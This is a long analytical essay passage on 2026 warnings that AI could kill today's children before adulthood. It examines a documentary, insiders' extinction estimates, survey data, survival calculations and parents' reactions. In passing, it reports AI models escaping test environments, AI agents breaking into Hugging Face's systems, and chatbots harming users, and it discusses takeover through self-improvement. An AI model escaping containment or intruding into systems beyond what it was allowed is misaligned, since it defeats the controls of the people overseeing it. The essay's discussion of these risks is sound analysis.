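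Costanza-Chock's objection is more serious and starts from Harris's sentence. On the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Amnesty International counted at least 168 dead, most of them children. Costanza-Chock writes that the families of these children already know they won't make it to high school. According to the commentary, American forces used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets throughout the campaign, and Anthropic's AI model Claude works inside Palantir's systems. Roher interviewed the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on camera but didn't ask them about their companies' military contracts.

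Costanza-Chock concedes that the film was finished before the war began. But the Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025. The commentary also lists harms within the United States, such as software that helps landlords screen tenants and drives up rents in California. The film does spend a little time on AI that produces fake nude images and on AI that has told people how to kill themselves, so the commentary exaggerates when it claims that nobody in the film mentions existing harms.

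None of this counts against the forecast. Children can die in a war now and be in danger from superintelligence later, and someone who cares about the first may well care about the second. The commentary also doesn't adequately support the link between AI and the school. American forces used Maven in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that Maven selected this building, or that a human planner without it would have spared the school.

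The criticism does apply to how Harris's line affects an audience. Harris asks American parents to imagine losing their own children, and they are likely to feel that more sharply than the deaths of strangers' children in Minab. Costanza-Chock puts "our" in quotation marks for this reason, and asks whose children are already being harmed. A campaign that relies on parents' special duties to their own children can make a possible death at home seem more urgent than an actual one abroad. Costanza-Chock also uses children's deaths to move the reader, though these deaths, like those in Nashville, had already happened.

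### A small audience and a sudden alarm

The makers wanted people to see the film in a crowd, but not many did. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, the film took $646,020 on its opening weekend in 786 cinemas, fell by 61% the next weekend, and had made $1,271,825 in the United States after two weeks. At an assumed ten dollars a ticket, that is about 127,000 people, and the average cinema would have sold around 27 tickets a day across all its screenings on the opening weekend. Many viewers must therefore have sat among empty seats.

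Bad reviews did not hold the film back. Rotten Tomatoes classed 86% of 57 reviews as positive, although Metacritic's weighted average was only 65 out of 100. A Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished in September called the reception mixed. "I had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact," Roher told the Journal.

He was speaking the week Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned publicly that rogue AI could destroy civilization. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views. Friends and relatives began calling Roher to ask how worried they should be, and he said he was "starting to see the conversation and interest shifting". His film had been out for almost six months and had not yet reached Netflix, so Coxon's warning is a more likely cause of those calls than the film. The same report described the view that AI will cause extinction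 as a fringe opinion among industry experts, which qualifies Inskeep's reference to "AI researchers or scientists".

Netflix added the film on 15 September, about a week after Coxon's warning. Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it, but far fewer did. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) reproduces the company's list for 14 to 20 September, on which the tenth most popular English-language film had 2.2 million views. On the list The Futon Critic published for the following week, the tenth had 2.5 million. *The AI Doc* isn't on either list, and it had fewer views than *Shrek* even at the height of the alarm. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the running time, so they aren't a count of people. The film may still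 have found several times its cinema audience on Netflix.

*Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), an article about the release by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, argued that several of the film's warnings had since come true, because AI models had escaped test environments and the heads of leading companies were calling for a slower pace. The escapes are evidence for one step in the argument for extinction, that capable systems will find ways around the limits people set for them. But they are not evidence that extinction would come before about 2040, when a child born in the year of the film's release would start high school.

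## How likely is it that a young child will not reach adulthood?

On 8 September 2026, the day he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced both posts. Unlike the stories about Nina and Harris's acquaintances, Hubinger's post gives a probability with a time limit, which anyone can turn into a figure for a child of a given age.

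### Two posts that readers merged

Coxon's sentence has a deadline about four years away but no probability. It reports what other people believe could happen, so the sentence would be true even if they put the chance at one in a thousand. Hubinger gave his own estimate, which covers about ten years. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports that Coxon's own figure was a 10% chance of extinction in ten years if the companies don't get things in check.

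A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, stating that Anthropic researchers estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The article itself reported Hubinger's estimate correctly. Fitting a 10% risk into the roughly four years before the end of 2030 more than doubles the risk in each year.

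Neither man showed how he had reached his view. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof, though she credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since he had worked there for about three years. But Marcus treated whether a hostile AI could kill everyone as a separate question, and he saw less reason to trust AI researchers on how wars are fought or how the world works outside their field. Hubinger's 10% is therefore good evidence of what a senior insider believes but much weaker evidence of the risk. We can still work out what his estimate would mean for a child if it were right.

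### From ten years to a childhood

The simplest assumption is that the yearly risk, meaning the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, stays constant. If the risk over ten years is 10%, humanity has a 0.9 chance of getting through ten years, a 0.9 × 0.9 chance of getting through twenty, and so on. The chance that extinction comes before a child turns eighteen is then

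1 − 0.9^(years left ÷ 10)

A five-year-old turns 18 in thirteen years. If the chance of surviving ten years is 90% and the risk is the same every year, her chance of reaching adulthood is 0.9^1.3, or about 87%, which leaves a risk of about 13%. The yearly risk is just over 1%. For other estimates, 0.9 can be replaced by the corresponding chance of surviving ten years.

| Risk over ten years | Newborn | Aged 5 | Aged 10 | Aged 16 |
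|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 17% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 25% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 13% |

The figure is higher for a newborn than for a sixteen-year-old only because a newborn has more years left before adulthood. Both face the same risk in any one year. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so the figures for newborns and five-year-olds assume that the risk continues at the same rate afterwards.

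These risks are high compared with the others children face. In the United States, roughly 1% of newborns die before eighteen, more than half of them in their first year. Among children who reach five, the figure is about 0.3%. A 13% risk would be about forty times that. Even at 1% per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, AI would be several times more likely to kill an American five-year-old before adulthood than all accidents, illnesses and violence combined. Campaigners who want parents to take the danger seriously therefore don't need to tell them that their children will probably die.

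Harris's acquaintances must believe in a much larger risk. A parent who expects a five-year-old not to reach high school must put the chance of catastrophe within nine years above 50%. If the yearly risk is constant, 50% over nine years works out to about 7.4% a year, or 54% per decade. That yearly risk is about seven times what a 10% estimate implies. A parent who accepted the 10% figure should think the same child has about a 91% chance of reaching high school. Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%, which sets no upper limit, but someone who thought extinction more likely than not would presumably have said so.

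### If the danger comes early or late

Hubinger probably doesn't think the yearly risk is constant. In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that view, the yearly risk is low now and rises as superintelligence gets closer. It might fall again if people built a superintelligence and found that it was safe.

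The timing of the danger can change a child's risk of dying before adulthood a good deal, even if Hubinger's ten-year estimate stays the same. If the whole 10% falls in the next five years and the danger then ends, a newborn, a five-year-old and a ten-year-old each have a 10% risk, and a sixteen-year-old has about 4%. If the next five years are safe, the 10% falls in the five years after that, and the danger then continues at the same rate, the newborn's risk rises to about 24% and the five-year-old's to about 16%, while the ten-year-old's drops to about 6%. The sixteen-year-old would be an adult before the danger began.

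Others who spoke up that week gave even less information for estimating the risk. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That suggests the danger could come early, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%. He was also describing a loss of control, and he wrote elsewhere that "most people could die" after one, so some children could survive.

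### Answers without a date

Most of the figures people quote for the risk from AI have no deadline. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, the median answer to the undated question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

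AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A tenth of the invited researchers replied.

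None of these numbers can be put into the formula, because nobody knows how many years they cover. A researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking of the next ten years, which would give a five-year-old the same 13% as Hubinger's estimate. If she meant the next hundred years, with a constant yearly risk, the child's risk is about 1.4%. If she expects no danger until after 2040, the child's risk is zero. One version of the question in the 2023 survey did specify the next hundred years, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) again reports a median of 5%. Spread evenly over the century, that is less than 1% for a five-year-old.

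Individual researchers also leave out the date. After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. A five-year-old's chance of dying this way before adulthood would be 59% if he meant within ten years, or about 9% if he meant within a century.

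Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. He thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys, so a parent who gets 10% from a chatbot may only be getting an average of what people have already written.

The surveys' questions have also drawn criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. If others like him declined, the averages are too high. But Portfolio notes that the surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less, and some of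 those researchers are very worried. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Forecasts with dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, and it does ask about particular years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

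A child who is five in 2026 turns eighteen in 2039. If the yearly risk is constant between 2030 and 2050, the experts' medians imply that the chance of such a catastrophe by 2039 is about 0.5% with slow progress and about 3% with rapid progress. Her own risk would be lower, because an event can count as such a catastrophe even if most people survive it. Hubinger's estimate implies a risk to her of more than four times the larger figure. The gap may partly reflect different expectations about AI progress. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do.

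The risk to a young child depends as much on how soon very capable AI arrives as on how dangerous it would be. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A child aged five in 2026 would be 29 in 2050. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042, when the same child would be 21.

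These dates weaken the childhood claim even for someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2042, and a 90% chance that it would kill everyone if it did. The chance that it arrives before the five-year-old turns eighteen in 2039 is then below 50%, so the chance that it kills the child by then is below 45%. She should expect the child to grow up, and to be in great danger soon afterwards. To conclude that the child probably won't reach eighteen, she also needs to expect superintelligence earlier than those researchers did.

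She might be right to. Half of the probability falls before a median date, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. Their median date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But these forecasts depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to a difference of more than 69 years between the median date for machines that can do every task and the one for the full automation of labour, though the two sound nearly the same. Whether a parent pictures the danger in her child's lifetime or her grandchildren's may depend on which date she reads.

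### "Most experts"

Campaigners have used a higher range. In February 2026, when more than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices, PauseAI (2026), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in a press release. He said "most experts" think the chance of human extinction is between 10 and 50 percent if companies build a superintelligence. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

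The surveys don't quite support Russell. When he spoke, the latest published AI Impacts survey was from 2023. In it, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is at most a bare majority. In the 2024 survey the share was 51%, but some of those researchers will have given more than 50%, which is above Russell's range, so the share within his range was probably below half. Both surveys counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

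In his defence, Russell was describing the risk if someone builds a superintelligence. The general survey question includes futures in which nobody does, so researchers who answered 5% might have answered 10% or more if asked about his scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for rapid progress are closer to that scenario, but the median expert's estimate was 10% by 2100, the very bottom of Russell's range, for a catastrophe that might leave nine in ten people alive. He could have said that "about half of AI researchers who answered a survey put the risk at 10% or more", which would have been accurate and still alarming.

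His range assumes that superintelligence arrives, so a child's risk also depends on how likely that is while she is young. If the chance is 40%, a 10 to 50% risk becomes 4 to 20%, even assuming that extinction would follow before she turned eighteen. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of about 17%, but the comparison doesn't specify when the danger would come.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

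These calculations all depend on someone's estimate, and some critics think such estimates are worthless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no special knowledge to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. But AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory predicts when it would. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can use a forecaster's record to check whether she is good at judging extinctions.

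People who give such numbers sometimes say that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that, inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety told them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If a parent calculates 12.8% from Hubinger's figure, the result is more precise than the estimate behind it, which may be only a feeling.

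Hubinger's fear depends on AI that keeps improving itself. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that nobody has come close to showing that this can happen without people directing it. He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists can produce many of the parts, but after seventy years they still can't get them to sustain one another. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His comparison is a reason to doubt a confident forecast, but not a strong reason to be confident of the opposite, since a difficulty in chemistry need not have a counterpart in software. The claim about childhood also depends on timing, because if self-improvement takes thirty years to work, today's children will be adults by then.

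The best reply to the sceptics is that decisions can't wait for reliable estimates. A government that does nothing because it lacks one is in effect assuming that the risk is small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for concern on minimal assumptions. It says that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than ten years away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five, and that nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.

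This reply supports research and precautions, but it doesn't support a claim that a particular child will die. It depends on not knowing how large the danger is, so someone who relies on it can't also say that she knows the danger is large and close. If nobody can estimate the risk, as the sceptics argue, then nobody can assure a parent that it is negligible either. Rough estimates are still useful for checking whether a speaker's words match her own beliefs, whatever the true risk is.

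### Could, may and will

On this evidence, it is fair to say that children alive today "could" die before adulthood because of AI. Hubinger, about half of the surveyed researchers and some critics of the warnings accept that the danger is real enough to discuss, and no one has shown that it must come after today's children have grown up. It is also fair to say "may" if the speaker gives a number and says whose estimate it is.

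Saying that a child "will" die before adulthood implies a far higher risk. If "won't live to eighteen" means 95% certainty, someone who says it of a five-year-old must believe the risk is about 90% per decade. At the same level of certainty, the father with a four-year-old, who gave humanity seven years, must believe the risk is about 35% per year. No survey of researchers comes near either figure, nor does Hubinger's public estimate. "Probably won't" is less extreme but still requires a risk of more than 40% per decade for a five-year-old. The few people who hold such views can report them as their own, as Nina's mother did, but they can't present them as what experts expect.

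A speaker who trusts Hubinger could say, "One of the people responsible for making AI safe thinks there's a more than 10% chance that it kills everyone in the next ten years. If he's right and the danger continues, a five-year-old has at least a one in eight chance of dying that way before she grows up." That is longer than "she won't live to start secondary school", but a listener can see which part to dispute.

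## Parents who march, lobby and worry in 2026

Coxon and Hubinger warned of a danger to everyone, but some parents who read warnings like theirs thought first of their own children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report of 28 September, describes Molly Kinder scrolling through such posts on her way home after taking her children to elementary school in Washington. She "stopped dead in her tracks" a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye.

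Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three, left her job as a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to found an organization that focuses on AI's effect on jobs. In the Bulgarian translation of the CNN report on Vesti.bg, she recalls reacting at once as a mother rather than as a policy expert. She said that keeping her children alive was a biological instinct, shared by every parent and every animal, and that she had never before felt real fear of something outside her control. She cleared her morning to write a long series of posts about it.

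Nobody has reason to doubt that Kinder felt this, but her feeling isn't evidence of how large the danger is. If Hubinger's figure is right and the risk is the same every year, her four-year-old has about a 14% chance of dying this way before adulthood. Kinder's expertise in jobs does little to help her judge that figure, so she was in much the same position as any other parent at the school.

Liz Black, a 41-year-old writer who lives outside Philadelphia, had her son three and a half years ago, around the time Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME. Before deciding to have a child she had thought hard about climate change, but not about AI. A line her mother had once written, that life is worth repeating, helped her decide, and she now has it tattooed on her arm. She describes the fear of AI as a constant low noise at the back of her mind and feels that a few companies are holding everyone hostage.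 She tries not to let the what-ifs take over, and says she has to believe that she, her husband and her son have a future. Even on Hubinger's figure, the odds are in her son's favour.

Polls taken by early September found that 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. They did not necessarily expect extinction, since people can survive a serious threat, and the finding as CNN reported it gives no date. Still, parents' worries seem to have changed. In The Star's *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI* (2025), a father of boys aged seven and nine cited deepfakes and thousands of possible new threats that he had never learned to detect. He also found it "really hard to predict anything over five years", a difficulty that applies to predicting what will happen to a four-year-old before she is eighteen.

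### A photograph in Congress

A mother from North Carolina went to Washington in September with PauseAI US. The group, which Holly Elmore founded and runs (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), seeks an international freeze on AI development (PBS, *Connections with Evan Dawson*). The mother met staff of her members of Congress, held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked what they were doing to curb the threat from AI. Vesti.bg reports that she ended every meeting in tears. She asked CNN not to name her because she works as a therapist and didn't want her worry to affect her patients.

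Her question was fair. The staff could answer it without accepting any forecast, by describing a bill or explaining why their boss opposed one. The photograph showed them on whose behalf she was asking, but the question would have been complete without it. Constituents often talk about their children to their representatives.

When a woman cries about her daughter in a meeting at her representative's office, her tears make the meeting harder, though she presumably didn't plan them. A staff member who thinks extinction very unlikely could say so to a calm visitor, and she could argue back. If she is crying, he may only assure her that the office takes the matter seriously. She then goes home without learning what her representative thinks, which is what she came to find out.

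Her daughter is also nearly an adult. The mother believes that if nobody stops the technology and it advances beyond human control, nothing she wanted for her daughter will happen. This is a fear about the daughter's adult life. "She may never grow up" would be a weak warning about a sixteen-year-old, because on Hubinger's figure the chance of AI killing her before she turns eighteen is about 2%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of it killing her before she turned forty would be about 22%.

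### Who chooses the messenger

A mother doesn't need anyone's permission to speak for her own child, but when an organization brings her, other people have also made choices. De Simone reports in *A future worth fighting for* that PauseAI US held a conference in Washington in April 2026, at which dozens of people from 18 states met their representatives to ask for a treaty pausing AI. Helping constituents get a meeting is ordinary lobbying. If a mother brings a photograph of her child and the idea was hers, the group has only helped her deliver her message. If an organizer suggested it because pictures of children work well on congressional staff, her fear is just as real, but the staff are reacting partly to a technique.

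The difference affects what a listener can conclude. One mother's fear is evidence only of how she feels. An organization with thousands of supporters can send the ten who speak most movingly, and a staff member who meets all ten may decide that parents everywhere feel the same way. A poll is a better guide to how parents in general feel. An organization also has some responsibility for the people it sends. The mother had to describe the worst thing she could imagine in one office after another, and her daughter is old enough to have her own view on whether strangers should see her picture.

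Paid campaigns depend less on chance than a volunteer's visit does. The mother was one visitor among many. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, spent $1.2 million on advertisements in her home state alone. Viewers know that somebody paid for an advertisement and can allow for that, but it is harder to know how much allowance to make for a volunteer.

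Some parents approach lawmakers on their own. In the week of Coxon's resignation, two of them approached Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, while he was watching his daughter play field hockey. The Hindustan Times reports that they told him their concerns about AI and asked, "What is going on?" He had already introduced bills to increase AI oversight. They were talking to a fellow parent as well as a politician, but they asked for information, and he was free to answer that he thought the danger was small.

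These parents can offer only limited evidence. Matthew Raine described to senators in 2025 how a chatbot had behaved towards his son before the boy's death (Fortune, 2025), while the mother from North Carolina could tell the staff only what she feared.

### Krueger and Scelfo

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told CNN that parents' wish to protect their children is one of the most powerful forces in the world. He started the one-sentence statement on extinction that researchers and public figures signed in 2023. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that informs the public about the dangers of more powerful AI and mobilizes people to respond. He has no children, partly because of what he thinks could happen if people lose control of it. But he has tried to imagine how parents feel, and he thinks he would be outraged at people so openly gambling with his child's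 life.

He is probably right about how strong the wish is, but it isn't always a reason for a halt. A father whose daughter has an incurable disease might want AI companies to go faster. Krueger's remark about gambling is a better argument because it rests on consent, and people without children, like Krueger himself, can also make that objection.

He also said he felt more hopeful than he could remember feeling in more than fifteen years of worrying about this, because people outside the field had started to talk about it. He sees a race between the people building the technology and the people organizing to stop them. The alarm among parents is therefore partly good news to him, though a mother who has just stopped in the street with her phone in her hand probably wouldn't see it that way.

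Julie Scelfo, a journalist in New York with three children, is not convinced that extinction should be the top priority. She founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, which would rather address harms that are already happening and believes that doing so will also protect future generations. Her own main concerns are children's education and mental health.

Scelfo and the mother with the photograph disagree about what to work on, but that doesn't mean Scelfo loves her children less. Which of them is right depends partly on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction this century is one in a thousand, Scelfo's priorities are easy to defend. They are much harder to defend at Hubinger's 10% per decade, because rules about how children use chatbots wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Such rules might help indirectly by giving governments some practice at regulating these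 companies. Scelfo also has an advantage with lawmakers because she can show them children who have already been hurt.

### Few signs about children

Accounts of the 2026 protests record very few placards that mention children, although interviews and essays mention them often.

The best documented march took place in London on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI, a group called Pull the Plug and several others marched from OpenAI's office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google. One participant, who was at a protest for the first time, later described the placards and chants, none of which mentioned a child. About half of the placards were in PauseAI's colours, with messages such as "if you can't steer, don't race". Others asked companies to wait until experts agreed that AI would not cause human extinction, and some had drawings of sad electrical sockets. The crowd chanted that it did not want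 to die.

The speeches were different. The participant complained that one of the hosts kept mentioning threats to children, women and young girls. The participant didn't specify the threats, which may have had nothing to do with extinction, since AI can also produce fake nude images of schoolgirls. The participant had come because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if a company builds it. They thought that most of the speeches were poor and that general hostility to technology companies had crowded out the one subject they cared about.

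The host's appeal to children seems to have put off somebody who already accepted the forecast. Other people who had marched broadly agreed with the account, but a full-time PauseAI volunteer answered that such readers weren't the main audience. The march was mainly for the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them. This is reasonable, and a host addressing several hundred people with different worries may appeal to children because nearly everyone cares about them. But listeners then can't tell which danger the host means. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that marchers that day often raised data centres and their water use, and that some feared relying on AI tools would weaken people's thinking.

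On 13 April, close to 100 people attended a PauseAI US rally in front of the Capitol in Washington. Sam Altman's home had been the target of an attempted firebombing three days earlier, and PauseAI US and similar groups were facing questions about the attack. De Simone, the group's organizing director, mentioned children twice in his speech. He first included "mothers hugging their children" in a list of scenes from human history, along with lovers dancing under the stars and songs around a campfire. Later he said that "if we have grandchildren one day", they will ask where we were in these years.

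Neither line says that children alive today will die. The second assumes that things go well enough for the listener to have grandchildren. It puts a little pressure on listeners by making them imagine explaining why they stayed at home, but they could still answer that they thought a treaty was a bad idea. Most of the speech relied on other arguments. De Simone asked the crowd to imagine NASA launching astronauts on rockets that it couldn't steer and that had a 20% chance of blowing up, and said that AI companies were doing this with the whole planet. That comparison includes a probability, which listeners can challenge.

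Yeni Şafak quoted three protesters at a later march in London, held after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Chris, 33, thought AI could pass human level within one or two years and might wipe out human life. Josh, 24, and Alastair, 60, also spoke of extinction. None of the quoted remarks is about children.

These are only a few events, and most signs go unreported, but the pattern may have a simple explanation. People at a march are speaking for themselves, and "we don't want to die" already covers their families. Mentioning a child may matter more when one person is trying to persuade another across a desk or beside a hockey pitch.

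### Guilt and panic

CNN found parents worried by the warnings asking strangers in online forums for advice and support. One wrote about constantly questioning reality, wondering what the point was, and feeling guilty for having brought a child into the world. Others shared articles and podcasts in group chats and tried to work out whether they were right to worry or were falling for exaggerated hypotheticals.

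Guilt is the saddest of these reactions because it is misplaced. A woman who had a baby in 2021 did not create the danger, and very few people were talking about it then. Krueger imagined being angry with the companies, but this mother heard the same warning and blamed herself. Campaigners can't fully control how a listener reacts, but they probably make guilt more likely when they dwell on the child and say little about who is taking the risk.

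The fear can also spread within families. *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction* (Meaker, 2023) profiled Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, whose niece had a panic attack after he warned her about AI. A man who would like to have children with his girlfriend wrote online that he tries not to bring up AI around her, because a podcast about it made her very anxious. He added that his own work was unlikely to make any difference to AI. If the same is true of her, the podcast frightened her about something she can do little to change, and research on fear appeals suggests that people in that situation tend to respond with avoidance.

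Distress doesn't prove that a warning was wrong. A doctor should tell a father that he has cancer, even though the news will upset him badly. She should also give him an accurate account of his chances, and she would think about when and how to tell his children. People who warn about AI rarely choose their audience so carefully. A post on X reaches a senator and a thirteen-year-old who can't vote at the same moment. The Hindustan Times mentions a vice president of a cybersecurity company in Texas whose teenage children brought up the "Matrix world" over dinner.

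Some parents act on their worry, though not always in ways that would help. In Oliver's *Wait, Wait, Don't Tell Me*, an American columnist with three children half-jokingly lists the supplies she is collecting for her family, including wound dressings, firewood and toilet paper. These would be useful if an attack shut down the power grid, which is the kind of event she has in mind, but not much use against a superintelligence trying to take over the planet. Others protest. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, as partly an effort to turn people's anxieties into collective action. Collective action may well be better for a worried mother than reading forums alone at night, though the mother from North Carolina had taken action and was still crying when she talked to CNN.

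A child who hears such warnings may also remember them for decades. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a man who grew up during the Cold War recalls his teachers telling the class how their parents would die in front of them after a nuclear attack. He thought it would take a miracle for him to reach his tenth birthday. He says a lifetime of such predictions has made him a little sceptical of the warnings about AI, although he has begun to change his mind. His teachers could still have been right about the danger, since a war could easily have happened, but his account shows how a forecast that children will die young can make them trust later warnings less.

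### Whether to have children

The warnings also lead some people to question whether to have children. One person who had always wanted a family asked on an online forum whether it still made sense. They had planned to go ahead in case the predictions were wrong, but the idea came to distress them as the danger seemed to get closer. They wondered whether it would be their fault if AI killed the children, and whether they could look at a child without already mourning. They also suspected that a childhood needs hope for the future, and that without it even a happy one would be false.

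Parents disagreed strongly with this last idea. One with a toddler remembered their own childhood as books and games, with no thought of the future. Another pointed out that every child dies eventually and that he doesn't spend his time with his daughter grieving over it. A third had worked for MIRI for about four years, in what they called roughly the gloomiest group of forecasters there is. This parent was having a baby that year and evidently still thought a child's life worth starting.

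One parent, however, had given up on a second child because their estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and because they thought another baby would get in the way of work to reduce the risk. Another answer was that the first years with a baby are exhausting and most of the rewards come later, so people who really expect disaster in two years might prefer not to spend that time caring for one. That reasoning is sound, but it applies to very few people, since even a couple who accept Hubinger's figure should expect a baby born now to grow up.

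Someone else compared the situation to the centuries when smallpox and other diseases killed a large share of children and people had families anyway. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but as another reader replied, those parents could hope that some of their children would live, whereas extinction would kill all of them, however many they had.

Julia Wise, who has several children, writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that she thinks it possible that AI will kill many people, but also possible that it will bring an age of plenty, or that her children will have ordinary lives "with better phones". On whether it is fair to have children, she argues that a reasonably happy life is better than none, even if it ends early. Young children seem to her to have a good time overall, so she thinks another five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. When she and her husband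 asked their older children, the children said they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer.

Wise's argument is convincing against the guilt that parents expressed in the forums. But she assumes that the worst outcome is death rather than lasting misery, and says she hasn't properly thought through what would follow otherwise. One reader objected that nobody can consent to being born. Children who are asked whether they are glad to exist are also a biased sample, since those who were never born can't be asked. Neither her argument nor these objections weaken the case for preventing extinction, because if ten years of a child's life are good, eighty are much better. A parent can agree with Wise completely and still lobby Congress to prevent it.

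In *IApocalypse*, the French philosopher Marianne Durano (2026) argues that humanity's extinction has already begun, because people have stopped having enough children and robots are going to replace the missing ones. She quotes Jean-Louis Constanza, co-founder of a French robotics company, who says that countries chose AI fifty years ago when they stopped having children. Durano sees AI as a symptom, rather than the cause, of a society giving up on building a future its children would want.

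She is stretching the word "extinction", because a falling birth rate leaves time to recover. She also repeats the mistaken figure of 10% by the end of the decade. But she does identify an awkward possibility for campaigners, that a warning meant to protect the next generation could make it smaller by frightening people out of having children. If the forecast is wrong, that loss will have been for nothing. Krueger is one of the people who have made this choice, at least in part, but CNN's interviews and the forum posts can't show how many others have.

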